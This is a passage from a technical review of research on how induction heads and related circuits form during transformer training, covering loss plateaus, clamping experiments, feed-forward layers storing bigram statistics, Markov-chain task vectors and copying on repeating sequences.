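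The loss function also affects training time. Gibson and colleagues use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. Its gradient divides by that probability. In the item-label task, the correct label starts with a probability of about 1/(2N), so dividing by it would cancel one of the two small factors. By this rough estimate, training on this task with cross-entropy would take time proportional to N instead of N². With ten states, the predicted probabilities don't shrink as the sequence gets longer, so the choice of loss should matter much less.

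The dependence on initial weights comes from how each model represents matching. Musat and colleagues and Gibson and colleagues merge the query and key matrices into one, which can have a nonzero gradient even when all its entries are zero. Wang and colleagues keep two separate weights, as in a standard transformer. The gradient on each is proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially from their initial size and would stay at zero if they started there. Starting them at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 doubles the length of the plateau.

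In Wang and colleagues' second stage, the previous-token head is already complete, so its formation can't explain the plateau. The second layer alone is enough to cause a delay, because its query and key weights depend on each other and the simpler rule makes up a larger part of the loss.

### Theorems that include a feed-forward layer

The training theories discussed so far all analyse attention-only networks. *What One Cannot, Two Can* includes a feed-forward layer in its convergence theorem but assumes that this layer is already optimal, meaning that it outputs the correct packed context uₙ even when the attention head supplies a wrong vₙ. Training adjusts only the first head's preference for each distance and then, in a second stage, the sharpness of the second head. The proof omits layer normalisation in the first stage and restores it in the second.

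For the first-order chains that the theorem covers, the assumption about the feed-forward layer is harmless because uₙ is the current token. For longer contexts, the same assumption would skip the difficult step of removing the oldest token. An appendix extends the analysis to chains of any order, but it uses the construction with two first-layer heads, which doesn't need that step. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that gradient descent finds the ReLU threshold in the single-head construction.

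Chen and colleagues prove convergence for a model whose feed-forward layer does learn its weights for the different sets of lags. They train this layer first, then the first attention layer, and finally the sharpness of the second.

In the first stage, the ratio between the weights of two sets grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the difference in their modified mutual information. In the earlier example with two kinds of sequence, the ratio of the weight for lag 1 alone to the weight for lags 1 and 2 together would grow at a rate proportional to 0.06, the difference between their scores. In this way, a feed-forward layer can learn which tokens to compare if the attention heads already deliver them separately.

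That condition requires each first-layer head to start with a strong preference for its own lag. Chen and colleagues describe this as a slight break in the symmetry between heads, but with three heads and a window of three tokens, their formula requires every head to give at least 98.9 per cent of its attention to its own lag from the beginning, even in the most favourable case. The first layer therefore copies almost perfectly before the feed-forward layer starts to learn.

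The theorem also requires long sequences, a minimum probability for every transition, at least as many heads as lags in the window, and a second layer that starts with almost uniform attention. The sharpness of that layer's attention is at most of order L^(−3/2) and stays there during the first two stages. The second stage then takes time of at least order L^(5/2). This bound results from the staged procedure and is not a prediction for ordinary training.

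The feed-forward layer converges at an exponential rate, the first attention layer at a polynomial rate and the second at a logarithmic rate. Chen and colleagues argue that, because these rates differ so much, the same order should arise without separate training stages, and they report similar results when they train everything together. Since their feed-forward layer computes products of its inputs directly, the proof doesn't show that a ReLU layer would learn the same selection.

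### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues test which parts cause the delay in an actual network by supplying some of the circuit's activations from the start of training and letting the network learn the rest. They call this clamping. It shows what slowed the training, which ablating a finished model does not.

Their model has two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each input contains two images of handwritten characters with random labels, followed by a character from one of the same two classes. The default task has 50 classes and five labels. On the plateau, accuracy is about 50 per cent, because the model has learned to choose one of the two labels in the context but not which one is right. This resembles the stage in Musat and colleagues' theory when γ has grown and the model outputs an average of its input.

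For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues kept only one head in the second layer:

| Parts supplied from the start | How the loss falls |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Plateau and a similar drop |
| The whole first-layer operation | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
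| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Smooth decline |

Perfect attention to the previous token hardly helps by itself, because the network still has to learn to write that token into the residual stream and use it. The plateau largely disappears only when the network has just one part left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the first-layer operation, the matching of queries and keys, and the copying of the label, which correspond roughly to α, β and γ.

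Earlier accounts usually treated copying as easy, and in the theory of Musat and colleagues it's the quickest part to develop, but the clamping results suggest that copying can cause much of the delay. The symmetry of the theoretical model may explain the difference, since one number, γ, controls copying for all labels, while the model in the experiments has to learn a separate embedding and output for each label.

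Experiments that varied the data support this explanation. Adding image classes slowed only the learning of matching, and adding labels slowed only the learning of copying. Each change delayed the full circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models in the same way, though they tested only the small image task.

Extra heads also speed up learning. Each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task alone, but took longer than the full network. In the fully trained network, the strongest head reached about 98 per cent accuracy without the others, and the others together did about as well without it. Training had therefore produced several overlapping copies of the circuit.

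## Experiments on Markov chains: dividing work between attention and feed-forward layers

Most theories of how the induction circuit forms leave out feed-forward layers or fix in advance what they compute. Experiments on Markov chains can include both attention and feed-forward layers and test what each contributes, because the researchers know exactly which statistics the training data contain.

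The task that Bietti and colleagues designed is a useful starting point because solving it requires knowing both the bigram statistics that all sequences share and the trigger characters' successors, which change from sequence to sequence.

### Weight matrices as lookup tables

To see where each kind of knowledge is stored, Bietti and colleagues simplified their two-layer transformer. They left the embeddings and several other matrices at their random starting values and trained only four matrices: one matrix of attention scores per layer, the output matrix of the second attention layer, and a single feed-forward matrix at the end, without a ReLU.

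They interpret each of these as an associative memory, a matrix that links input vectors to output vectors. Adding vuᵀ to a matrix links u to v, because multiplying by u then gives v(u · u), which is v if u has length 1. A matrix can store many links at once:

W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼuᵢᵀ, so that vⱼᵀWuᵢ ≈ αᵢⱼ.

The approximation works if the different vectors are almost at right angles, as random vectors are in high dimensions. Their dot products are typically about 1/√d, or 0.09 for the width of 128 in most of these experiments. Four sets of links are enough for the task:

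| Matrix | Input | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer attention scores | a position | the position before it |
| Second-layer attention scores | a possible trigger | the first layer's record of the same character |
| Second-layer output | the character that attention retrieves | the logit of that character |
| Feed-forward layer | the current character | every possible next character, weighted by the logarithm of its bigram probability |

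Bietti and colleagues then checked the trained matrices against this design. They counted how often the strongest link in the attention matrices was the expected one, and compared the feed-forward layer's predictions for each character with the corpus bigrams. The feed-forward layer learned the bigrams early, while the induction head took longer to form.

In a separate experiment without the feed-forward layer, they froze some matrices for the first 300 training steps. The output matrix could learn its links on its own while attention was still nearly uniform, but the attention-score matrices learned nothing until it had done so. The second layer's scores were also easier to learn before the first layer's than after. Musat and colleagues later derived the same order theoretically.

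The induction head and the feed-forward layer both add to the logits, so they can conflict. If the triggers are the same in every sequence, the feed-forward layer can leave them out of its table. If the triggers vary, any character might be one, and the induction head responds to every repeated character. The trained models usually favoured the retrieved character, but they tended to follow the stored statistics when that character was one of the most likely successors in the corpus. This makes sense because an unusual successor is better evidence of a trigger than a common one.

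Later in training, both the output matrix and the feed-forward matrix drifted away from the simple design. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer had started to use the induction head's output, which it receives through the residual stream. A linear layer can do little with that combination, because its response to a current character t and a retrieved character h is just the sum of its responses to each.

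The simplified model has few other places to store the bigrams, so finding them in the feed-forward matrix is weak evidence about ordinary transformers.

### Removing a feed-forward layer

In a stronger test, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024, *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*) trained a model with ordinary ReLU feed-forward layers in both of its layers, then removed one of these feed-forward layers.

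The task has one trigger character. In each sequence, a randomly chosen character follows the trigger half the time, and a "noise" token follows it the other half. The noise token is the same in every sequence. It resembles "the" after "John gave a book to", where "the" is a common continuation in any text, while "Mary" is likely only if the context mentions her.

Every sequence ends with the trigger, so the best prediction gives the sequence's own character and the noise token a probability of 0.5 each. The full model came close to this. Removing the second feed-forward layer raised the probability of the sequence's own character to about 0.98. In the full model, then, attention raises the logit of the sequence's own character, and the feed-forward layer raises the logit of the noise token by about the same amount.

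A model could solve the task without this division, since a statistical induction head could estimate both probabilities by counting what followed earlier triggers. But counting is imprecise in short sequences. With four earlier triggers, for example, the noise token follows exactly two of them in only 6 of 16 cases. A model that stores the fixed probability of 0.5 in its weights avoids this error.

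The trained attention layer attended to places where the sequence's own character followed the trigger and ignored places where the noise token did. A model first trained without noise attended to both until further training on noisy sequences removed its attention to the noise.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti attribute the division to the feed-forward layer learning the noise token before attention does. They analyse a one-layer model with a linear feed-forward layer, starting from zero weights. At the last position, the feed-forward layer always receives the trigger's embedding, so every training sequence reinforces the same link between the trigger and the noise token. Attention at first averages over the whole sequence, in which any one token has only a small share. Its signal for the noise token is weaker by a factor of N, the vocabulary size. Attention needs on the order of N sequences to learn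 the link reliably, while the feed-forward layer needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of N.

After the feed-forward layer has learned the noise token, the next gradient step makes attention favour positions just after a trigger, especially those without noise. The analysis covers only these first steps, and the second result assumes unlimited data. The analysis explains why the feed-forward layer learns the noise token first, but doesn't prove that the division of work lasts to the end of training.

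Models without feed-forward layers can also learn the noise token. The value matrix of their attention layer stores it in a single direction, the one the matrix amplifies least. Removing this direction gives clean predictions when the noise probability is small. Training tends to put the common pair in feed-forward layers when they are available, but models can learn the task without them.

### Trimming feed-forward weights in language models

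Chen, Bruna and Bietti looked for a similar division in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout its training. They applied LASER, an existing method that keeps only the strongest directions of selected weight matrices, to feed-forward layers.

| Prompt | Comparison | Full model | After trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Madrid is located in" | "Spain" relative to "the" | 0.16 times as likely | 11.3 times as likely |
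| 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to" | The right name relative to "the" | 2.3 times as likely | 12.3 times as likely |

These figures are for the checkpoint after 14,000 training steps. In the Madrid example, trimming reduced the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. The order of learning also matched the synthetic task. The model predicted "the" after about 10 steps but started to prefer the right name only after about 2,000.

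The two prompts test different things, however, because "Mary" is in the context and "Spain" has to come from the weights. The researchers treat both as reasoning because the answer depends on more than the last word. Trimming removed a generic continuation but left at least some of the model's stored knowledge. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that feed-forward layers hold all stored knowledge and attention handles all use of context.

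Trimming can also remove something useful. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0 to 66.1 per cent when the prompt included one worked example. But with the standard eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7 to 82.3 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.0 to 53.8 per cent.

### Tracing four circuits

Gibson and colleagues traced how information moves through every layer of a small transformer, including its feed-forward layers. Before training, they drew K random ten-state Markov chains and generated all training sequences from them. A model can then predict the next state by counting what happened in the current sequence, or by identifying which of the K chains produced the sequence and recalling that chain's transition probabilities.

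Recognising a known chain takes much less context than counting transitions, but it doesn't help with a new chain. With K = 128, an ideal predictor that identifies the chain from pairs of states is near its best after about 100 states, while one that counts transitions needs around 10,000 to do about as well.

The transformer has two layers, each with one attention head and one feed-forward layer of 256 hidden units. Its residual stream has a width of 64. Gibson and colleagues treat each earlier component's contribution to a later component's input as a separate edge. If queries, keys and values count separately, the network has 23 edges.

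The researchers replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. Edges that scored above 0.25 on a normalised scale formed a first version of each circuit. They then replaced all the other edges at once, tested whether adding or removing single edges made a difference, and made a few corrections as a result.

Depending on K and the stage of training, they found four circuits:

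| Circuit | First attention layer | First feed-forward layer | Second attention layer | Second feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting single states | averages over the sequence | turns the frequencies into logits | no main role | no main role |
| Recognising a chain from single states | averages over the sequence | combines the frequencies with the current state | no main role | helps to retrieve the chain's probabilities |
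| Counting pairs (the statistical induction head) | copies the previous state | encodes the pair | finds matches and averages over them | turns the average into logits |
| Recognising a chain from pairs | copies the previous state | encodes the pair | averages over the whole sequence | retrieves the chain's probabilities |

The first circuit does not use the current state, since it predicts only how common each state is. The second uses the same frequencies to identify the chain, then uses the current state to select the right transition probabilities.

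Unlike in attention-only models, the second attention layer of the induction circuit took its queries, keys and values mostly from the first feed-forward layer. That feed-forward layer computed a new vector from the current and previous states, and the second attention layer used this vector for both matching and copying.

Induction doesn't require this route through the first feed-forward layer. The circuit still formed when Gibson and colleagues removed that layer in the experiments on N/log N timing. They suggest that the layer may clean up the pair or convert it into a more convenient form. Ten states give only 100 possible pairs, so 256 hidden units are enough for a separate response to each. Edge tracing shows that the trained network relies on this route, but it doesn't show what the feed-forward layer adds to the information.

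The second feed-forward layer has a clearer purpose in this circuit, because it can approximate the logarithm needed to turn proportions into logits. Attention produces proportions, but the inputs to the output softmax should be logarithms of probabilities, up to an additive constant. If one state followed the current state twice as often as another, their logits should differ by ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the proportions are 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.3. A linear output layer would make the difference three times as large in the second case. Attention-only constructions avoid the problem by using the average itself as the prediction.

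### Why the pair code must be nonlinear

In the circuit that recognises a chain from pairs, the first feed-forward layer does something that linear layers can't. Write xᵢ for the vector of the state at position i. After the first attention layer, the residual stream contains xᵢ + Vxᵢ₋₁, where V is the matrix that copies the previous state. If the second attention layer averaged these vectors directly, the result would be

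average(xᵢ + Vxᵢ₋₁) = average(xᵢ) + V · average(xᵢ₋₁).

Apart from the ends of the sequence, both averages on the right contain only the frequencies of single states, so the information about which state followed which is lost. Applying another linear map before averaging wouldn't help, because the result would also split into two separate parts.

Two repeating sequences make the loss visible. In A A B B A A B B … and A B A B A B A B …, half of the states are A and half are B, so any linear code has the same long-run average for both. Now add a ReLU unit that computes max(0, a + a′ − 1), where a is 1 if the current state is A and a′ is 1 if the previous state was A:

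| Long-run average of | A A B B … | A B A B … |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a′ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| max(0, a + a′ − 1) | 1/4 | 0 |

The unit responds only to the pair A A, so its average is the frequency of that pair. Bietti and colleagues noted the same limitation in linear memories, which cannot assign a new output to a combination of two inputs.

The induction head avoids the problem because it selects matching positions before it averages.

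The argument leaves out layer normalisation, which is slightly nonlinear because it rescales each vector by an amount that can depend on the pair. This nonlinearity could preserve some information about pairs without a feed-forward layer. In the trained network, though, the important edges were those through the first feed-forward layer.

### Exchanging the summary of a sequence

Gibson and colleagues call the average of the pair codes a task vector, because it should carry information to the last feed-forward layer about which chain produced the sequence. To test this by patching, they ran the model on sequences from chain A and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then ran it on sequences from chain B and replaced that layer's output with the saved vectors.

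Suppose the current state in the second sequence is 3. If the task vector identifies the chain and a separate path supplies the current state, the patched model should predict what chain A does after state 3. The patched model's predictions closely matched those of an ideal predictor that inferred the chain from the first sequence and took the current state from the second. Patching in the opposite direction gave the corresponding result, and so did replacing the output of the first attention layer in the circuit that uses single states.

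The task vector could contain the chain's identity or a compressed table of pair frequencies, and patching alone can't show which. The researchers therefore trained linear decoders to extract each from the vectors. In networks that had memorised the chains, the chain's identity was easier to decode than the frequencies.

The circuit diagram comes from a model trained on K = 32 chains and is less complete for larger K. At 64 and 128 chains, a model restricted to the traced edges did poorly, and the researchers had to restore many more edges to recover its performance. Patching still worked in both cases, so the evidence for the task vector is stronger than the evidence for the exact connections around it.

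### Two thresholds in the number of chains

Networks trained on few chains learned to recognise them, while networks trained on many learned to count pairs. The behaviour changed abruptly near K = 94. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with K = 94, changing only the random starting weights, some formed an induction head quickly, while others still had none after 50,000 steps.

They attribute this threshold to a race between circuits. The induction head takes about the same time to form whatever K is, but the circuit that recognises the chains takes longer to form when there are more of them. Once one circuit predicts better, the network gives it more weight in the output. The other then receives a smaller gradient and develops more slowly, even if it would eventually predict better.

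The researchers tested this account with two changes to training:

- They cut the gradient on attention to the previous state to a tenth, without changing what the network computes. This slowed the induction head and roughly doubled the threshold.
- They told the second feed-forward layer which chain had produced each sequence. This sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold.

Both results fit the race account. The first is more informative because the network could still represent the same solutions as before, so limited capacity can't explain the change.

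Above the first threshold, an induction head may be temporary. With enough training, the network can switch to recognising its training chains, which lowers the training loss but makes predictions for new chains worse. The switch takes longer as K increases. Extrapolating this delay suggests a second threshold near K = 7,000, where the delay becomes infinite. Another estimate, from the fraction of chains that networks memorise, puts this threshold at about 5,000. Both are extrapolations, and the exact value is uncertain.

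The network may be unable to store that many chains. Each chain has 90 free transition probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, about seven times the number of weights in the network.

To locate the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model that receives pairs of states directly, encodes each pair with one feed-forward network, averages the codes, and decodes the average with a second network. Deepening the encoder barely changed the number of chains at which memorising stopped helping. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers reduced that number about tenfold, and widening the task vector increased it. Recognising a chain thus seems to be easier than storing and retrieving its probabilities, and in the transformer the second feed-forward layer does that retrieval.

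### Generalising without an induction head

The design with a task vector also works on chains the model hasn't memorised. When Gibson and colleagues trained the smaller model on a very large number of chains, it predicted new chains about as well as pair counting does, provided the task vector had at least about 100 dimensions. This model has no attention and never searches for earlier occurrences of the current state.

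Ten states give 100 possible pairs, so a vector of this width can hold the frequency of each pair. The decoder then only has to select the row for the current state. An induction head needs less space because it collects only the successors of the current state, but it has to search again whenever the state changes.

The full transformer can do the same. The researchers forced its second attention layer to average uniformly, which makes matching impossible. With a residual stream about 100 dimensions wide, the network still went through all four types of behaviour, including pair counting on new chains. So accurate predictions on new chains are not sufficient evidence of an induction head, even in a two-layer model.

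With few training chains, the smaller model memorised them instead of generalising, even when its task vector was wide enough to hold every pair frequency. The design would also scale poorly to language, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the vocabulary size. A language model could use it only for a small part of the vocabulary or with heavy compression.

### Inferring a task from examples

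A model that recognises a process and then applies stored knowledge can also give answers that are nowhere in the context. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied how such an ability develops, using items and labels instead of Markov chains. Each of three tasks assigns labels to the same 64 classes of items in a different way. The model sees four labelled examples from one task and then has to label an item that is never among them, so it can't look up the item's label there.

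Their main model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a feed-forward network that chooses the label. It learned in three phases:

| Phase | Accuracy | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | the query item attends to itself | the query item attends to itself |
| 2 | about 75% | the query item attends to the labels | the query item attends to itself |
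| 3 | 100% | each label attends to its item | the query item attends to the labels |

In phase 1, the model does not use the examples. It has stored the three possible labels of each item but has to guess which task applies, so it is right about a third of the time.

In phase 2, the model uses the labels in the context without linking them to their items. Minegishi and colleagues explain why this helps in a simpler version with two tasks and K classes. Each task uses every label exactly once, and the two tasks never give an item the same label. The query item therefore has two candidate labels. If one of them already belongs to another item in the context, the other must be the answer. With four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the model has to guess between the two. The expected accuracy is 79 per cent for 8 classes and 56 per cent for 32. Models restricted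 to the phase 2 attention pattern matched these predictions almost exactly.

In phase 3, the first layer links each label with its item, much as a previous-token head does. The second layer gathers information from all the examples, whereas an induction head would attend to the one that matches the query. The circuit therefore shares its first step with induction, but after that it resembles the circuit for recognising Markov chains.

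To check that these attention patterns matter, the researchers trained models that could use only the patterns of a single phase. Each model levelled off at the accuracy of its phase, and the model with the phase 3 patterns reached 100 per cent almost immediately. Much of the delay in normal training is therefore time spent finding the right attention patterns.

The phases are harder to see in models with several heads. In a two-head model, one head kept the phase 1 pattern while the other developed the phase 3 pattern, and accuracy rose smoothly. A smooth learning curve therefore does not rule out abrupt changes inside a model.

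The phase 2 and phase 3 patterns also appeared in a standard transformer with feed-forward layers between its attention layers. In GPT2-XL, a pretrained model with 48 layers, labels attended to their examples mainly in early layers, and the query attended to labels mainly in middle and later layers. These results come from comparing attention maps, without interventions on the feed-forward layers, so they do not show which weights store the answers for each task.

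## Experiments on repeating blocks: copying around a cycle

In a Markov chain, the next token is partly random, so even a perfect model often gets it wrong. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by repeating a random block of tokens, as in A B C D E F A B C D E F. The first cycle is unpredictable, but every later token is a copy of one the model has already seen. This sequence repeats every six tokens, so its period is six.

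### Two rules for the same sequence

An induction head solves this task by matching content. But if the period is always six, a model can instead copy the token five places before the current one. One attention layer can do this from position alone, without a previous-token head.

When all tokens in the block are different, both rules copy from the same position, so neither the loss nor an attention map can tell them apart. Other sequences can:

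| Sequence so far | Prediction from matching the last token | Prediction from a fixed period of six |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E F A B | C | C |
| A B C D A B C D A | B | D |
| A Z C D E F A B | none, since B is new | C |
| A B A C D E A | B or C | B |

*Phase Space Attention* (Maitra, Sood and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copying from a fixed distance back predicts the right token. Each sequence contains a block of random tokens at a random position, followed by one repeat. When the block length was constant, copying from one fixed distance predicted every token in the repeat. When the length varied between 24 and 48 tokens, the best fixed distance was right only 6.5 per cent of the time. So if the block length never changes, a head can attend to exactly the same positions as an induction head without matching any tokens.

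Varying the period does not rule out a model that infers the period from the context and then copies from that distance, much as a selective induction head infers a lag. Such a model would still have to compare tokens to find the period, so it would need some content matching too.

### Which rule training favours

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied what a model learns when both kinds of rule fit its training data. In each sequence, a trigger token appears twice, and the model must predict the token that followed it the first time. During training, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between its successor and the second trigger. With three fillers in each gap, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5, so a model can store this link between positions without using the tokens'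 identities.

The test sequences have unequal gaps. With one filler in the first gap and five in the second, the second trigger is still at position 9. The answer is now at position 3, so the stored link leads to a filler.

Varying the gap length in training weakens this shortcut. Each length needs its own link between positions, and only sequences of that length strengthen it. The induction rule for a trigger gets stronger with every sequence that contains the trigger. Kawata and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the ratio

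R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ q_ℓ/ℓ,

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap length ℓ. The model learns induction if R is low enough, and the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers. R is 1 if every gap has length 3, and about 0.27 if lengths 3 to 8 are equally common. In an experiment with two triggers, position dominated the attention scores in the first case and the trigger dominated in the second.

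The proof covers only a one-layer model whose embeddings already include the previous token, with one gradient step for each of its two weight matrices. But a three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers behaved similarly under ordinary training. Training on a wider range of gaps made it more accurate on unequal gaps, although the change was more gradual than in the theory.

The way a model represents position also matters. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on repeating blocks of 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 or 10 digits. One model used rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between positions, and the other used absolute positions. Both were almost perfect on the block lengths used in training. On blocks of 7 digits, the rotary model remained accurate while the other did much worse. On blocks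 of 2, 3, 11 and 12 digits, the rotary model lost some accuracy but was still much more accurate than the other.

The model with absolute positions reached about 80 per cent on period 2. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the even periods in its training data, because a block of two digits also repeats every 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, so a rule for any of those periods gives the right answer. The rotary model's success on period 7 cannot come from one stored distance, but we cannot tell from the accuracy figures whether it matched digits or inferred the period.

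### Four repeats of six letters

A small forum study examined the internals of models trained on sequences with a fixed period. Each sequence had 24 letters, made up of four copies of a random six-letter block. The models had four attention heads per layer, no feed-forward layers and 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. One model had two layers, and another had a single layer whose keys also contained part of the previous position's key, a technique from Olsson and colleagues that makes induction possible in one layer.

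The one-layer model with mixed keys reached a loss of 1.24 and the two-layer model 1.40. Neither solved the task well, since an ideal model would be uncertain only during the first block and would average a loss of about 0.71 over the 23 next-letter predictions. If the reported losses are averages of the same kind, the two models typically gave a predictable letter a probability of only about 50 and 40 per cent, respectively.

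According to the study's analysis of weights and attention patterns, two heads in the one-layer model copied the letter five places back, following the fixed-distance rule even though the mixed keys would have allowed content matching. The other two heads lowered the logits of the last few letters, and the direct path from embedding to unembedding lowered that of the current letter. The first-layer heads of the two-layer model also suppressed recent letters.

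Suppression is useful because, when a repeating block has six different letters, ruling out the five most recent letters leaves only one candidate. The study calls the heads that suppress recent letters "anti-induction heads". *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) instead uses the term for a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token before it.

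The suppression rule fails when a letter occurs twice in a row. On blocks such as AABBCC, the loss rose to 2.31 in both models. Blocks made of three such pairs can occur in the training data, but only about one random block in 17,600 has this form. The models had learned a rule that is usually right, since a random letter matches the one before it only 1 time in 26.

Another test began with 12 letters that did not repeat, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, and measured the loss on two possible continuations:

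| Next 12 letters | One layer with mixed keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| ABCDEFABCDEF | 0.73 | 6.42 |
| XYZRSTXYZRST | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The one-layer model slightly favoured the most recent six letters, while the two-layer model strongly favoured the first six. According to the study, this is because second-layer heads use output from a first-layer head to find the first occurrence of the next letter, then copy it.

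The loss of 6.42 is hard to reconcile with ordinary induction, which would get nearly all of ABCDEFABCDEF right. The two-layer model probably relied partly on position, because the block boundaries were in the same places in every training sequence. The study covers only one period and very small models, and its author was less confident about the two-layer mechanism. Even so, the models followed clearly different rules while having similar losses on ordinary test sequences.

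Repeated letters also cause problems for content matching that uses only the current token. In AABBCC, A follows the first A and B follows the second, so a model has to look further back. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* tests this ability in a two-layer attention-only language model. The input contains two patterns that differ only in their first and last tokens, such as "A X B" and "C X D", and ends with "A X". The model should prefer B to D.

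| Tokens in each pattern | Probability of B | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.049 |

Patching pointed to a first-layer head that spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens, which explains why the preference disappears at length 6. A further test suggested that this head's output contains little information about the order of those tokens. Content matching can therefore resolve some repeats within a block, but in this model it would confuse contexts that contain the same letters in a different order.

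### A second step without a second layer

Mixed keys give a single layer the record of the previous token for free. A 2026 forum experiment instead let one head in a layer read the output of another. It used repeating blocks of 16 to 48 tokens from a vocabulary of 256, and compared three arrangements of attention heads:

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer, heads side by side | No induction head; loss on the repeated part stayed near 2.8 |
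| One layer, one head after the other | Induction head formed slightly earlier than with two layers |
| Two layers | Induction head became sharper and the loss fell further |

A loss of 2.8 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 16 tokens. The side-by-side heads copied from a fixed spread of distances covering the possible periods, and only about 6 per cent of their attention went to the correct position. They had learned to copy without matching, because neither head received the other's output as input.

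Corrupting the keys raised the loss more than corrupting the queries or values, which fits the standard circuit.

Induction thus needs one attention step to finish before another begins, but both steps can be in the same layer. This is consistent with the lower bound of Sanford and colleagues, because all heads in their one-layer model run at the same time. The sequential model also arguably has two layers in effect. Its attention stayed less sharp than the two-layer model's, which the experiment's author suggests may be because it had no layer normalisation between the heads.

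The second step doesn't need its own weights either. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, on p-hop induction. In this task, the model applies the induction rule p times, each time starting from the token it has just found. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this by looping a number of times proportional to log p, and small looped models learned the task well in experiments.

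Maitra and colleagues looked for the second step inside ordinary transformers with 2 to 16 layers, trained on their blocks of varying length. These models predicted about 99 per cent of the repeated tokens correctly. A linear decoder trained to read the next token from the residual stream after the first layer was right in 0.86 per cent of cases, close to the chance rate of 0.78 per cent. The next token therefore becomes linearly readable only after a later layer.

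Adding to each query and key a multiple of its change since the previous position changed the result. When the multiple was at least 0.5, the decoder averaged 76 per cent accuracy after the first layer. In two-layer models, removing this addition from the first layer alone lowered the final accuracy by 86 percentage points, almost as much as removing it from both layers. The models had learned to use the one-layer route, even though their final accuracy of 88 to 94 per cent was lower than that of ordinary models.

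In a separate test with single-layer models, changing only the keys gave 94.9 per cent accuracy, changing both queries and keys gave 81.1 per cent, and changing only the queries left accuracy below chance. A single layer can therefore do induction if its keys carry information about the previous token, but not if only its queries do.

### Refining the prediction over many layers

Sander and Peyré (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, construct a transformer for periodic sequences. This transformer also begins by recording the previous token. Each token is a unit vector, and the next token is a function of the current one, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). The function differs between sequences, so the model has to infer it from the context.

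The first layer has two attention heads and a feed-forward layer. One head copies the previous token and the other copies the current token. To let the heads tell these positions apart, the construction gives position t the number (−1)ᵗnt. The product of two such numbers is positive if the positions are an even distance apart and negative if the distance is odd. The head that copies the current token uses this product as its attention score, and the head that copies the previous token uses the negative of the product. Both heads' attention becomes exact as n grows. The feed-forward layer then marks the start of the sequence and puts the tokens into the format that later layers need.

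A stack of identical attention layers then refines an estimate uₜ of the next token, which starts at zero:

uₜ ← uₜ − η Σₛ a(t, s) uₛ + η Σₛ a(t, s) xₛ₊₁

The first sum runs over positions up to t, and the second runs over positions before t. The step size is η, and a(t, s) is the softmax weight based on the dot product of xₜ and xₛ. A separate head computes each sum. The head for the second sum works like an induction head with soft matching, while the head for the first sum subtracts the estimates that the model has already made at similar tokens.

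For example, take the sequence A B C A B C A, with the three token vectors at right angles. A match gets only e ≈ 2.7 times as much weight as a non-match, so the first refinement layer gives a blurred answer. The later layers remove most of the blur:

| Estimate after the final A, with η = 1 | Amount of A | Amount of B | Amount of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one refinement layer | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
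| After infinitely many | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 |

Sander and Peyré prove that, for any periodic sequence of this kind, the error of the fully refined estimate falls exponentially with the sequence's length. Each new pair of neighbouring tokens corrects the inferred function to be exact for that pair, although this can change its output for other tokens. Over a full cycle, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor. In the three-token example, the error after each cycle is eventually about a fifth of what it was one cycle earlier.

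This method requires many layers. If attention uses exponential weights without dividing by their sum, t refinement layers are enough to reach the final estimate at position t. For softmax attention, the proof requires the number of layers to go to infinity first, and Sander and Peyré conjecture that this number has to grow faster than the sequence length.

Their test on periodic sequences calculates this final estimate directly, so it checks the formula and not a trained transformer. With vectors of 15 numbers and periods between 20 and 40, the error falls exponentially, as the theorem predicts. They also trained a six-layer model on a related task in which a fixed rotation turns each vector into the next. After about 20 tokens, it predicted better than the construction with unlimited depth. However, training started from the constructed weights, so this result doesn't show that a randomly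 initialised model would find the same solution.

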